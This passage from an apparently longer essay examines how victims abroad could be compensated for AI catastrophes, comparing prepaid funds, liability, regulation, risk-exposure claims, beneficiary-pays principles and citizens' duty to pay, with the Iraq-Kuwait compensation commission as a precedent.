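### Funds that developers pay into beforehand

If the developer paid the full expected cost of 10 billion dollars into a fund every year, it could not escape it by going bankrupt later. This would correct its incentives, as long as the charge fell with the risk. A flat fee would discourage dangerous systems in general but would not reward a developer for making one safer.

Compensation would still be inadequate, because after ten years the fund would hold about 100 billion dollars, or 1 per cent of the 10 trillion dollar loss. Even if its investments earned 3 per cent a year after inflation, the fund would need more than a century to cover the loss. Governments would also have to agree on each system's risk before any accident, which is difficult because AI risk has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Weil prefers liability to a tax for this reason.

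A fund held by an international body outside the source state would at least solve the problem of that state refusing to pay. Governments could also spend part of the money before a disaster, for example on stocks of medicine or backup systems for hospitals and power grids. That seems better than saving all of it, since shares and bonds might be worth little after a global collapse. But the loss and damage fund shows how hard it is to get rich states to contribute even after the harm has begun.

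### Rules and bans instead of a price

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation on four points:

- who knows more about the risk
- whether injurers could pay for the harm
- whether victims would sue
- what each system costs to run

For the largest AI catastrophes, regulation has a clear advantage over liability because those responsible may be unable to pay for the harm, or there may be no one to sue. Liability has the advantage that developers understand their systems better than officials do. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly when used alone, since regulators know too little and injurers may escape paying.

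If forced to choose, Van der Merwe and colleagues would prefer regulation, with liability as a supplement. Weil replies that no set of rules could guarantee safety, short of a worldwide ban on AI models above a certain capability level, and that rules give companies little reason to look for better methods. That first claim can also support a ban on the most dangerous systems. If nobody can make such a system safe, and it might fail without a near miss first, then neither a safety standard nor a damages award would prevent the catastrophe. Weil accepts that governments may need to require approval before release if warning shots turn out to be unlikely.

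A ban has serious drawbacks. It would give up the benefits of systems that might have been harmless, and developers could move to states that did not join. Criminal penalties might deter executives whom damages would not. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that American senators from both parties want both criminal and civil liability. But prosecution also comes after the harm and requires a working court.

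### Catastrophes that liability could still cover

The table assumes the same developer, with 500 billion dollars to lose, and a source state that can add up to 4 trillion.

| Catastrophe | Developer alone pays | With the state guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that shuts ports, $10 billion | All | All |
| A computer worm that spreads worldwide, $300 billion | All, by giving up most of its assets | All |
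| A disaster across one region, $2 trillion | A quarter | All, over many years |
| A million deaths, $10 trillion | 5 per cent | 45 per cent, if the state is intact and willing |
| Extinction, or the collapse of courts everywhere | Nothing | Nothing |

Liability can still compensate victims of many disasters that people would call catastrophic, as long as the victims can trace the harm and the source state survives. For a loss of 2 trillion dollars, victims would depend on the source state's goodwill unless it had signed a treaty beforehand, which would be their main protection. The treaty would need to provide for a fixed public contribution, binding arbitration and holding some of the money abroad.

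A promise of payment has no value to a foreign population if the harm is extinction or general collapse. Its government would do better to bargain for inspections, limits on dangerous development and a say in whether that development goes ahead. The source state's existing duty of prevention gives that government a legal basis for some of these demands, and it can make them while there is still time to prevent the harm.

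## Whether being put at risk is enough for a claim to compensation

Most dangerous activities never cause the disaster people fear. A laboratory near a border might work with deadly viruses for thirty years without a leak, while fifty million people across the border live with a danger they did not choose. It is an open question whether the source state would owe them anything for bearing that risk.

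Under present law, being put at risk is mostly not enough for a claim to compensation. A state that neglects its precautions but does no damage owes at most satisfaction, such as an apology. Negligence law within countries generally gives nothing to a person who was endangered but not harmed. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023) challenges that rule. American courts are divided over whether people can sue about a defect that has not yet hurt them. *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (Scheuerman 2024) argues that such claims should fail because risk alone does not set back anyone's interests. A foreign population that wants compensation for exposure to risk alone therefore has to rely on moral argument.

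### What a person loses by being at risk

Suppose an intruder plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. The gun does not fire, and she never learns what happened. Almost everyone agrees that the intruder wronged her. Philosophers disagree about whether he also harmed her, which matters because compensation is usually payment for harm.

In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) argues that being at risk can itself be a harm. On this view, if two people both escape injury, the one who faced a risk is still worse off (Adler, Finkelstein and Huang 2003, *Preferences and Rational Choice*). By the same reasoning, the holder of a losing lottery ticket has benefited. An obvious reply is that people dislike risk only because they dislike injury, so someone who sleeps through a danger and wakes unhurt has what she wanted. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou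 defends the view that unwanted risk can harm people, but acknowledges that this view is widely unpopular.

Finkelstein's view may also count the same harm twice. Suppose one person faces a 50 per cent chance of a wound, another faces a 25 per cent chance of the same wound, and both suffer it. It would be odd to say that the first person suffered more harm. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk. But then the wound adds less harm for the person who was in greater danger, which is about as odd.

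In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) thinks that the person put at risk loses freedom. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path, which leaves walkers with one fewer safe option even if nobody steps in it. This account fits people near the laboratory, who may have fewer safe places to live, better than it fits the sleeper, who was not choosing anything. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who lives in a city. In a review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell, Anthony Sebok doubts that a risk the victim never notices reduces autonomy at all.

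The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that risk is a harm. He argues that with full information there would be no risks, only injuries that were going to happen and injuries that were not. Perry discusses *Hotson v. East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), in which a hospital was slow to diagnose a boy's hip injury after a fall. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25 per cent chance of avoiding disability, and the trial judge awarded a quarter of the full damages. The House of Lords reversed the award. On Perry's reasoning, the fall had either left enough blood vessels for the hip to recover or it had not, and the 25 per cent measured only the doctors' ignorance. *Lex Loci 2013* gives Finkelstein's reply that this argument works only if injuries are the only harms that deserve compensation.

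Perry's view of harm seems the most convincing, but an act can be wrong without harming anyone. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines a drunk driver who narrowly misses an unaware pedestrian. Rowe concludes that the risk was not a harm because it did not interfere with the pedestrian's interests, though it may still have been a wrong. David McCarthy would hold people liable for imposing risk as such. Handfield and Pisciotta defend this theory as promising in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*. A claim for money can therefore be justified even if risk is not a harm, as long as money is a suitable response to the wrong. It is not a suitable response in the sleeper's case. If a life is valued at 2 million dollars, the intruder would owe about 333,000 dollars for imposing a one-in-six chance of death, but no one thinks that paying this would give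 a rich intruder the right to play.

People who know they are in danger can also suffer ordinary losses. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, separates the claim that risk is itself a harm from the claim that it has harmful consequences. The laboratory's neighbours might buy vaccines or sell their homes at a loss, and they could claim compensation for those losses without showing that risk itself is a harm. But if the source state owed nothing else, it could avoid paying by keeping the laboratory secret.

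### Risks that people impose on each other

Drivers endanger each other every day, and it would be pointless for all of them to pay each other for it. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, explains this with a test of reciprocity. A victim may recover for injuries caused by a risk that is greater than, and different in kind from, the risks the victim imposes in return. Ordinary drivers impose similar risks on each other, so a driver is liable only if careless. An aircraft endangers people on the ground who do not endanger it, so its owner is liable for crash damage there even without carelessness. Two aircraft in the same airspace impose similar risks on each other, so liability between their owners again requires carelessness.

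Under Fletcher's test, liability does not depend on whether the risk was worth taking. In 1910 a Minnesota court accepted that a captain had acted reasonably in keeping a ship tied to a dock during a storm, but still made the shipowner pay 500 dollars for the damage. Fletcher contrasts his test with a rule that denies victims compensation whenever a risk's benefits outweigh its harms. Under that rule, a source state could defeat a claim by showing that its laboratory did more good than harm overall, even if its own people received nearly all the benefit.

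Two states with similar laboratories endanger each other about equally, but a state with none faces a one-way risk from its neighbour's. Similarly, states that host frontier AI developers expose each other to risk, but they also expose Kenya, which poses no comparable risk to them.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for the reciprocity test and argues that it matters more who benefits from the risk and how far each side could have avoided it. The point about benefits seems right, because if the laboratory gave its neighbours free vaccines, their claim would be weaker even though the risk would still be one-sided. Fletcher's test would in any case require compensation only for injuries, so the neighbours would get nothing as long as the viruses stayed inside.

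### A price for the laboratory

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, comes closer to paying people for exposure. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher of individual rights, asks whether one person may cross the boundary that another's rights create, as long as the first pays full compensation. This means leaving the other person no worse off than if the crossing had not happened. For acts that only might cross a boundary, Nozick considers three rules:

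1. Forbid the act.
2. Allow it if the actor pays the people it injures.
3. Allow it if the actor pays everyone it puts at risk.

The third rule would compensate the laboratory's neighbours even if nothing ever escaped. Nozick discusses this rule as a possibility, but it differs from his principle of compensation. That principle requires people who prohibit a risky activity to compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages, as Warren (2026) explains in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*.

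Applying the third rule requires putting a price on the risk. Suppose the laboratory has a 1 per cent chance each year of releasing a virus that would kill 1 per cent of the neighbouring population. This raises each neighbour's yearly chance of death by 1 in 10,000. Economists price small risks using the value of a statistical life, which they often estimate from the extra wages that people accept for dangerous work. At 2 million dollars per statistical life, the price is 2,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 200 dollars a person each year. For 50 million people, the total is 10 billion dollars a year, for a risk that would cause an average of 5,000 deaths a year.

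The laboratory would kill nobody in most years and 500,000 people in a bad one, so money saved in advance could fall far short of the loss. The same could happen with a fund for AI catastrophes.

Nozick's measure of compensation assumes that the people affected take reasonable precautions. If a vaccine stockpile costing 1 billion dollars a year would cut the risk by 40 per cent, the source state would owe 1 billion for the stockpile and 6 billion for the remaining risk, or 7 billion in total.

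Nozick also explains why full compensation may be unfair even when the sum is correct. Full compensation sets the price at the least the other side would accept. If the laboratory is worth 30 billion dollars a year to the source state and the neighbours would accept 10 billion, a negotiated price could fall anywhere between the two. If the source state just pays 10 billion, it keeps the whole 20 billion gain. Whether profit is itself a ground for compensation is a separate question.

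### Disputed odds and cheaper lives

The yearly bill depends on two numbers that the two states are likely to dispute.

| Added yearly chance of death | Average deaths a year | Bill at $200,000 a life | Bill at $2 million | Bill at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | $10bn | $100bn | $500bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | $1bn | $10bn | $50bn |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | $10m | $100m | $500m |

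When experts disagree about the risk, the payment depends on how their estimates are averaged. If half of them say 1 in 1,000 and half say 1 in 1,000,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, and the payment is 50 billion dollars at 2 million a life. A geometric average, which gives extreme estimates less influence, is about 1 in 32,000, and the payment is 3.2 billion. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ just as widely. The source state would choose the low figure and the affected state the high one, so an independent assessor whom both had accepted beforehand would need to set the payment.

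Some writers doubt that risk figures can support liability. A risk in the frequentist sense is how often a harm occurs in a group, and one person belongs to many groups with different rates. Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that imposing a risk in this sense should not make anyone liable if liability requires harm.

The value assigned to a life is the more troubling number. Poor people accept less money for the same danger because they need the money more, so estimates based on wages or spending are lower for them. At 200,000 dollars a life, the neighbours would receive 20 dollars each instead of 200. A source state could then save 9 billion dollars a year by moving the laboratory from a richer neighbour's border to a poorer one's.

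A source state that imposes a risk on another country without asking should value foreign lives at the same amount as its own citizens' lives. If that amount is 10 million dollars, roughly the American figure, the source state in this example would owe 50 billion dollars a year, and it might then decide to make the laboratory safer or close it. An economist might object that a poor country would rather accept a low price than lose the business to a richer one. That can justify a bargain the country has made, but the source state here did not offer one.

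### Asking fifty million people

If a hazardous activity needed the consent of everyone it put at risk, any one of them could stop it. Many people would say that the source state should ask its neighbours for permission and that money is beside the point. Nozick gives consent a similar role, since a person who agrees to a boundary crossing has no complaint about it. But if one person in a million refused, fifty people in a population of fifty million could each close the laboratory. The same rule would ground every aircraft that flies over someone who has not agreed.

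When people cannot be asked to consent to a risk, one can try to work out what they would have agreed to, as doctors do with an unconscious patient. Warren notes that such hypothetical consent generally matters only where actual consent is impossible. Even then, the comparison with the patient is poor, because a surgeon exposes the patient to risk for the patient's own sake, while a laboratory exposes its neighbours mainly for the sake of others.

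The source state cannot ask everyone it puts at risk. This is a good argument against giving each person a veto, but the state should still consult the neighbours' government, as the International Law Commission's prevention articles call for, without giving that government a veto. Governments do not always represent their people well. The Japanese fishermen's government, for example, gave up the fishermen's claims. The people nearest the laboratory should therefore have a hearing of their own.

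### Money, a voice or a stop

Finkelstein's and McCarthy's views and the third of Nozick's rules support paying people for exposure to risk. Payment is most suitable when the risk to each person is small, its size is reasonably well known, and the activity has a worthwhile purpose. The source state should then pay people who can neither avoid the risk nor share much in the benefit. If the risk is reciprocal, the payments would largely cancel out.

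A population that has lost safe options in the way Oberdiek describes has a stronger claim to a say over the activity than to compensation, because a say may let it recover some of those options. It could ask the source state to move the laboratory or build a second containment wall. A say is also preferable when the odds are disputed, because a government with access to the safety records can judge the danger for itself. Perry's view is compatible with this, because people have reason to prevent an injury even if they have no claim to compensation until it happens.

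The sleeper's case supports prohibition, since the game has no worthwhile purpose and the danger to one person is very high. A worthwhile activity may also have to stop until it is safer. Suppose new filters would halve the laboratory's risk at a cost of 6 billion dollars a year. A state that only had to pay the 10-billion-dollar price would not install them, because they would save it only 5 billion. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating defends stricter safety rules than this calculation would support, arguing that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits. By that standard, a state that can afford the filters should install them.

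Warren quotes the economist Murray Rothbard's complaint against Nozick that once people may use force against risky activities, there is almost no limit to what they may forbid. A frightened or hostile government could demand the closure of any foreign laboratory it disliked. A government making such a demand should therefore have to show evidence of a serious danger, though not proof that a disaster will occur. It should need less evidence if the disaster could kill most of the people who would be compensated, because money could not then make up for a mistaken decision to let the work continue.

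## Whether a state that profits from AI owes those abroad who bear its risks

In the laboratory example, a source state that paid its neighbours exactly what the danger cost them would still gain 20 billion dollars a year. Some philosophers would treat that gain as a separate reason to pay. Applied to AI, the claim is that a source state benefits from the taxes, wages, stock gains and strategic power its AI companies bring, while people abroad bear part of the danger and receive little of the benefit. This is a moral claim, because no general rule of international law makes a state pay merely because it profited. The International Law Commission's 1996 draft came closest to such a rule by listing the source state's benefit among the factors negotiators should weigh.

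The argument has four premises:

1. The source state gains from its AI companies.
2. Those companies' work endangers people abroad.
3. The people in danger share little of the gain.
4. Whoever gains from an activity owes something to the people it endangers, if they share little of the gain.

The 2026 breaches support the second premise, at least for small harms. The first and third depend on figures, and philosophers dispute the fourth.

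### How concentrated the gains are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Another Epoch AI estimate is that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent at the end of 2025. The second figure measures ownership rather than location, and American companies also build data centres abroad.

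China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the AI sales of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Outside China and the United States, Taiwan is a clear winner, since TSMC alone makes almost every leading AI chip there, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

A company's share price reflects investors' forecasts of its profits. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion, and the chip designer Nvidia $3.6 trillion. Some of these companies' shareholders live abroad.

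Some of the best tax figures come from California. In December 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in *California Economy and Taxes* that the state withholds about $14 billion a year in income tax on stock pay at ten large technology companies. Anthropic's share sale brought in an additional, one-time sum of about $1 billion in November. The $14 billion overstates California's gain from AI in one respect, because the ten companies sell much besides AI. But it leaves out other taxes, and the federal government taxes the same pay at higher rates.

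The larger sums are forecasts. Marsden (2026), in *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*, reports that California's projected tax revenue over three budget years has risen by $53 billion since the 2025 budget, largely because of capital gains from AI. Minnesota credits AI investment for a projected balance of $5.7 billion in 2028–29, but $5 billion of that is carried over from the current budget. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports that California's analysts have warned that a crash in 2027 could instead leave the state with an annual deficit of $35 billion.

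The American government has also sought a direct share of chip revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). Later that month Nvidia said the government had published no regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* puts the government's share at 25 per cent for a later chip, but also quotes Nvidia's chief executive describing the company's share of the Chinese market as "essentially zero", which would leave the government little to collect.

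Public ownership of AI companies is still a proposal. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes Sam Altman's suggestion that each leading company give 5 per cent of its shares to American public funds. Five per cent of Anthropic would have been worth $87.5 billion on its first day of trading, though Tech Times reported that the company was staying out of the plan.

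Strategic power is harder to price. The United States can decide which foreigners receive the most advanced chips and models, as it showed when it used export controls against Anthropic. Overall, the evidence supports the first premise strongly for the United States and less strongly for China. A country that only hosts a small developer may gain little.

### Three ways that benefit might create a debt

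Philosophers call the fourth premise, or something close to it, the beneficiary pays principle. They usually apply it to gains from wrongdoing. Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, starts with a person who sets fire to a neighbour's hedge and so owes compensation. Suppose the arsonist disappears. The hedge was worth 1,000 dollars, and without its shade another neighbour grows an extra 300 dollars' worth of vegetables. Butt argues that such an innocent beneficiary can owe the victim something, because a person who condemns an injustice cannot consistently keep what they gained from it. On a moderate version of the principle, the gardener owes at most 300 dollars, because paying more would leave her worse off than if nobody had burned the hedge.

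Critics ask why the gardener should pay more than another neighbour who is equally well off. Duus-Otterström (2017) replies in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* that the gardener's gain and the victim's loss come from the same injustice, which may give her an extra reason to help. Bashshar Haydar and Gerhard Øverland accept a strong duty to give up such gains only if further conditions are met. Robert Huseby rejects the principle altogether in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015).

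The principle is most convincing when the beneficiary holds something that belongs to the victim. If the arsonist had stolen 300 dollars and dropped the money in her garden, she would have to return it. But the sunlight never belonged to the hedge's owner, and tax on an AI company's profits is more like the sunlight than the stolen money. In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, Butt accepts that supporters of the principle have to explain which benefits create a duty.

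This version matters for AI mainly when someone other than the source state did wrong. Suppose a developer hides failed safety tests and releases a model early. It earns an extra 2 billion dollars and pays the source state 400 million of that in tax. The model then does 5 billion dollars of damage abroad, and the developer goes bankrupt. If the source state supervised the developer properly, it owes nothing under the law of state responsibility. Under the moderate version of Butt's principle, it would morally owe the 400 million, which is 8 per cent of the loss. If the state's own carelessness had caused the damage, it would owe all 5 billion whether or not it had collected any tax.

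A second version covers benefits from risky but lawful activities. Edward Page defends sharing the costs of climate change among states according to what they gained from the activities that cause it, many of which were lawful. Simon Caney objected to this kind of reasoning, arguing that industrialisation cannot have made people alive today better off because they would not exist without it. That objection hardly applies to AI, since most people who profit from it were born before it was profitable.

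Couto (2017), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, compares the beneficiary pays principle with strict liability, which also does not depend on fault. The comparison only partly supports the claim against source states. A quarry whose blasting breaks a window caused the damage, whereas the tax office only received some of the quarry's money. People also often gain lawfully at others' expense without owing them anything, as when a new bakery takes customers from an old one.

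AI differs from the bakery because it endangers people's lives and property, and that danger gives them a claim. The state's profit helps to settle who should bear the loss when nobody was at fault. It is fairer for a state that took part of the profit to pay than for a population that took none.

In the third version, benefit matters only because it makes the state able to pay. The gain need not be linked to the danger, so Norway, with its oil wealth, might owe as much as a country that became equally rich from AI. Heyward (2021) argues, about climate change, that the beneficiary principle must either stand on its own or be dropped, because it is superfluous if it merely supplements or limits the polluter-pays and ability-to-pay principles. In later work, Caney takes a middle position, in which wealth from harmful activity carries a heavier duty than other wealth.

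The choice between these versions also decides who should receive the money. Fornaroli (2025), in *On corrective and distributive requirements*, argues that the beneficiary principle can be defended only as a matter of distributive justice (fair shares), not corrective justice (putting a wrong right). If this is correct, the principle fits poorly with the idea that victims can claim compensation as a debt.

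### How much of the gain comes from the danger

A source state can object that most of its gain does not come from endangering anyone. Suppose a developer would earn 20 billion dollars a year with proper testing and earns 22 billion without it. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, the state collects 4.4 billion, but only 0.4 billion of that comes from skipping the tests. A claim based on benefit from wrongdoing should be limited to the 0.4 billion.

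It is harder to separate the gains that depend on risk from those that don't when the danger comes from the same ability that customers pay for. A model that is good at repairing software is usually good at finding ways to break into it, so removing the danger might remove much of the revenue. In that case, more of the state's gain depends on the risk, even if the developer takes every reasonable precaution. The amount owed for lawful risk should still depend on the danger or the harm rather than on the profit, because a profitable model may be quite safe.

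### Cheap AI services abroad

The third premise is less secure, because people abroad also gain from foreign AI. A student in Nairobi may get good tutoring for far less than it is worth to her. Someone whose benefits outweigh the risk has less reason to complain that the arrangement is unfair, just as free vaccines would weaken the claim of the laboratory's neighbours.

A country's total gain from foreign AI can offset its total risk even when some of its people gain nothing. Suppose 10 million of a country's 50 million people use foreign AI, and each gains 100 dollars a year after paying for it. All 50 million bear a risk that a fair assessor would price at 20 dollars a year each. The country gains 1 billion dollars a year and bears a risk priced at the same amount, but 40 million people bear the risk and gain nothing. If each person's gain offsets only that person's own risk, the source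 state still owes 800 million dollars a year.

People who do not use AI may still gain from it indirectly, for example through cheaper medicines, and a fair assessor would count those gains. But a low price should not excuse carelessness, just as a baker who sells good bread cheaply still owes compensation to a customer whom his delivery driver carelessly runs over. Foreign benefits can therefore reduce a claim for a share of the profits from lawful risk, but they should not reduce compensation for harm caused by a source state's negligence.

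### A careless state that earns nothing

Suppose a country attracts a foreign developer's data centre with a ten-year tax holiday, never inspects it, and collects no revenue from it. A model under test there then disables a hospital across the border, and patients die. The state has gained almost nothing, but if an inspection would have prevented the deaths, it owes full reparation under the law of state responsibility. A state can therefore owe reparation without having profited. At Bhopal, too, the parent company's profit was a weaker ground for compensation than its control and knowledge.

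If a state's benefit from AI is the reason it owes people abroad who bear the risks, a tax holiday for AI companies should not reduce what it owes. The state chose to leave that money with the companies, perhaps in exchange for jobs or influence. If tax holidays reduced the debt, a government could escape its duty by subsidizing the industry. Counting wages and share gains as the nation's benefit avoids this problem, but it raises the question of whether a government may charge taxpayers for gains that went to workers and shareholders.

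### Payments to endangered people and general redistribution

A payment is appropriate for a debt owed to people put at risk if they receive it because of that risk and the amount depends on the risk or the harm. A payment based on the recipients' poverty, or made equally to everyone, is general redistribution, which may be a good idea but needs a different justification.

| Remedy | What determines the amount | Where it fits |
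|---|---|---|
| Share of tax revenue | The source state's gain | A debt based on benefit, if the money goes to endangered people |
| Levy based on risk | The danger each developer creates | A debt to endangered people |
| Levy based on revenue | Each developer's sales | Mostly redistribution |
| Windfall Clause | Extremely large profits | Mostly redistribution |
| American public fund | The value of donated shares | Redistribution within the United States |
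| Security tools and safety information | What protection requires | A debt to endangered people |
| Cheap general-purpose AI | What the giver offers | Redistribution |

Requiring the source state to pay out a share of its tax revenue is the most direct way to make it give up part of its gain. But tax receipts rise and fall with the stock market. If they halved after a crash, the payments would halve too, even though models already released would be as dangerous as before.

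A levy could produce steadier income, though developers would pay it instead of the state. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. A 1 per cent levy on that revenue would raise $1.75 billion a year, more than twice the total pledged so far to the climate loss and damage fund. That is only about 21 cents for each person in the world, so governments would do better to spend it protecting those most exposed than to divide it equally. Like any flat fee, a revenue levy would not reward careful developers, and a levy based on risk would need an agreed way to measure that risk.

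*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company could not make without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to reducing harm from the AI that generated the profits. That last provision partly resembles a debt to the people whom the AI endangers. However, companies can decline to sign, and a company could cause serious harm without ever becoming profitable enough to pay. The source state itself would give up nothing under the proposal.

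*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way and reports a concern that taxes may be inadequate for profits on that scale. The reasons it gives for sharing AI profits include preventing a wider socioeconomic gap between leading and lagging nations, easing job losses, and compensating people whose work went into the training data. Each could justify payments abroad, but none depends on the recipients being in danger. A Kenyan writer whose books helped to train a model might deserve a payment even if the model were perfectly safe.

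The plan for an American public fund would do least for people abroad. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a fund that would share its returns with citizens, which would increase the American gain and leave the foreign share unchanged. The fund might also weaken supervision, because a government that owns shares in a developer loses money if strict rules lower the share price. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want protection from regulation in return.

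Access to AI can be worth more than money when it reduces the danger. A source state could give foreign hospitals tools that find weaknesses in their computer systems, and let foreign safety institutes test models before release. These measures protect even people who never use AI, and are most useful before any harm occurs. Free chatbots do not provide this protection, and a developer might offer them anyway to win customers. The source state should get credit only for help that people abroad would not otherwise have received.

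## Whether citizens should pay for their state's risky industries

When a source state compensates a foreign population, its own people bear the cost through higher taxes, future debt or poorer services. Collins (2016) observes that a state can meet a duty to compensate only if those under its authority lose out. They include people who opposed the industry, people too poor to have gained from it, and children who had no vote.

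International law determines what a state owes but mostly leaves the state to decide who pays at home. A government cannot refuse to pay a foreign claimant on the grounds that its taxpayers are innocent. But if there were no fair way to divide the cost among citizens, the moral case for making states pay would be much weaker. Several philosophers have tried to explain why making citizens pay can be fair, and most of them argue that people can owe money for harm they are not to blame for. Similarly, the owners of flats in one building all pay when their shared boiler floods the house next door, whether or not they were at fault.

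### Shared aims and shared benefits

David Miller, a British political philosopher, offers two models of shared responsibility in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). In the first, a mob terrorises a neighbourhood. Some throw stones and others only shout encouragement, but all share responsibility because they act on the same aims. A nation can resemble the mob if its people hold common beliefs that shape what their government does.

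In the second model, the workers who control a factory vote to keep a process that pollutes a river, although a minority wanted a cleaner, more expensive one. David Miller thinks the minority must still help pay for the damage, because they shared in the firm's benefits and had a fair chance to influence the decision. This model suits hazardous industries better because it does not require everyone to want the same thing.

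Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argues that neither model fits a nation. As a group grows, the first model describes fewer of its members, and their common outlook becomes vaguer. Ulaş also finds that the comparison with a worker-led firm fails in several ways. One obvious difference is that a worker can resign far more easily than a citizen can emigrate. *A Critique of David Miller’s Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models* goes further, denying that collective responsibility exists in the strict sense and holding that only individuals are responsible. This is a strong objection to blaming a whole nation, but a weaker one to sharing a bill, which the owners of the flats do without anyone being at fault.

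### Citizens of a state that protects them

Anna Stilz, an American political theorist, bases citizens' duty to pay on what the state does for them. People need a common authority to define and protect their rights to property and personal security. Stilz argues that a democratic state that does this acts in its citizens' name, whether or not they agreed to its policies, so they have to help repair the harm it does. They need not feel guilty about it. Stilz adds that excusing them would leave victims uncompensated and let people set up a powerful institution and then disown the damage.

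On Stilz's account, a state acts in its citizens' name only if it respects basic rights. That condition may be hard to meet, since some of the worst things states do violate basic rights. *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) argues that her account works only for acts that were unjustified but excusable. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, her main example, was not such an act, and probably no other historical case was either.

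In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Avia Pasternak argues that people who willingly take part in their state share in what it does, even if they do not support the particular policy. They take part by obeying its laws, paying its taxes and regarding themselves as members. In most democracies this covers most citizens, so the state may spread the cost among all of them. Pasternak concludes that most citizens of undemocratic states do not take part in the full sense and should not pay.

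Schwenkenbecher, in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, asks when citizens count as intentional participants. The answer depends partly on their attitudes, which tax officials cannot observe. Two neighbours may pay the same taxes and obey the same laws, one gladly and the other only from fear of prison. If the government charged the unwilling neighbour less, everyone would have a reason to claim to be unwilling.

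### Two arguments for asking less of ordinary citizens

Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist, thought that people share responsibility for injustices they help to sustain through ordinary, lawful acts. Someone who buys a shirt made in a sweatshop has not wronged the worker who sewed it, but is connected to her through the trade in cheap clothes. On this "social connection" model, the shopper should join others in changing the trade, and people with more power or privilege should do more.

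The model concerns the future, so it supports contributing to prevention more than compensating for past harm. It also extends responsibility to customers abroad, who help sustain the industry. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that if responsibility only concerns the future, a person who does nothing this year has nothing to answer for next year.

In *Not in their name*, Lawford-Smith argues that ordinary citizens are not culpable for their state's actions, because millions of voters and taxpayers do not deliberate and decide together as a cabinet or company board does. Lawford-Smith holds that the state's employees, who act for it, share the blame for its wrongs. The argument is persuasive about blame, but it seems harsh on a school nurse employed by a government that neglected its laboratories, though less so on the officials who ran the inspectorate.

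Lawford-Smith's argument does not settle who should pay. Few officials could afford a large international debt, and making junior inspectors personally liable for disasters would make them hard to recruit. Dismissing or prosecuting culpable officials seems better. The money must then come from people who are not to blame, and the other theories are attempts to identify which of those people should pay.

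### Iraq's payments for the invasion of Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 under Saddam Hussein, a dictator whom Iraqis could not vote out. The following year the UN Security Council affirmed that Iraq was liable for all direct loss and created the United Nations Compensation Commission to process the claims. The Council had already settled the question of liability and Iraq had accepted it, so the Commission was not a court. People forced to leave Kuwait or Iraq received a fixed $2,500, or $5,000 for a family, while larger losses needed more evidence.

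The money came from Iraq's oil exports, which would otherwise have paid for things Iraqis needed. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022) records how the share changed:

| Period | Share of oil income |
|---|---|
| From 1991 | Up to 30 per cent |
| From 2000 | 25 per cent |
| From 2003 | 5 per cent |
| Late 2014 to the end of 2017 | Payments postponed |
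| 2018 | 0.5 per cent |
| 2019 | 1.5 per cent |
| From 2020 | 3 per cent |

Claimants asked the United Nations Compensation Commission for $352 billion for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The Commission awarded $52.4 billion, about 15 per cent of that, and Iraq made the last payment in January 2022. By then Saddam Hussein had been dead for 15 years and most Iraqis had been born after the invasion.

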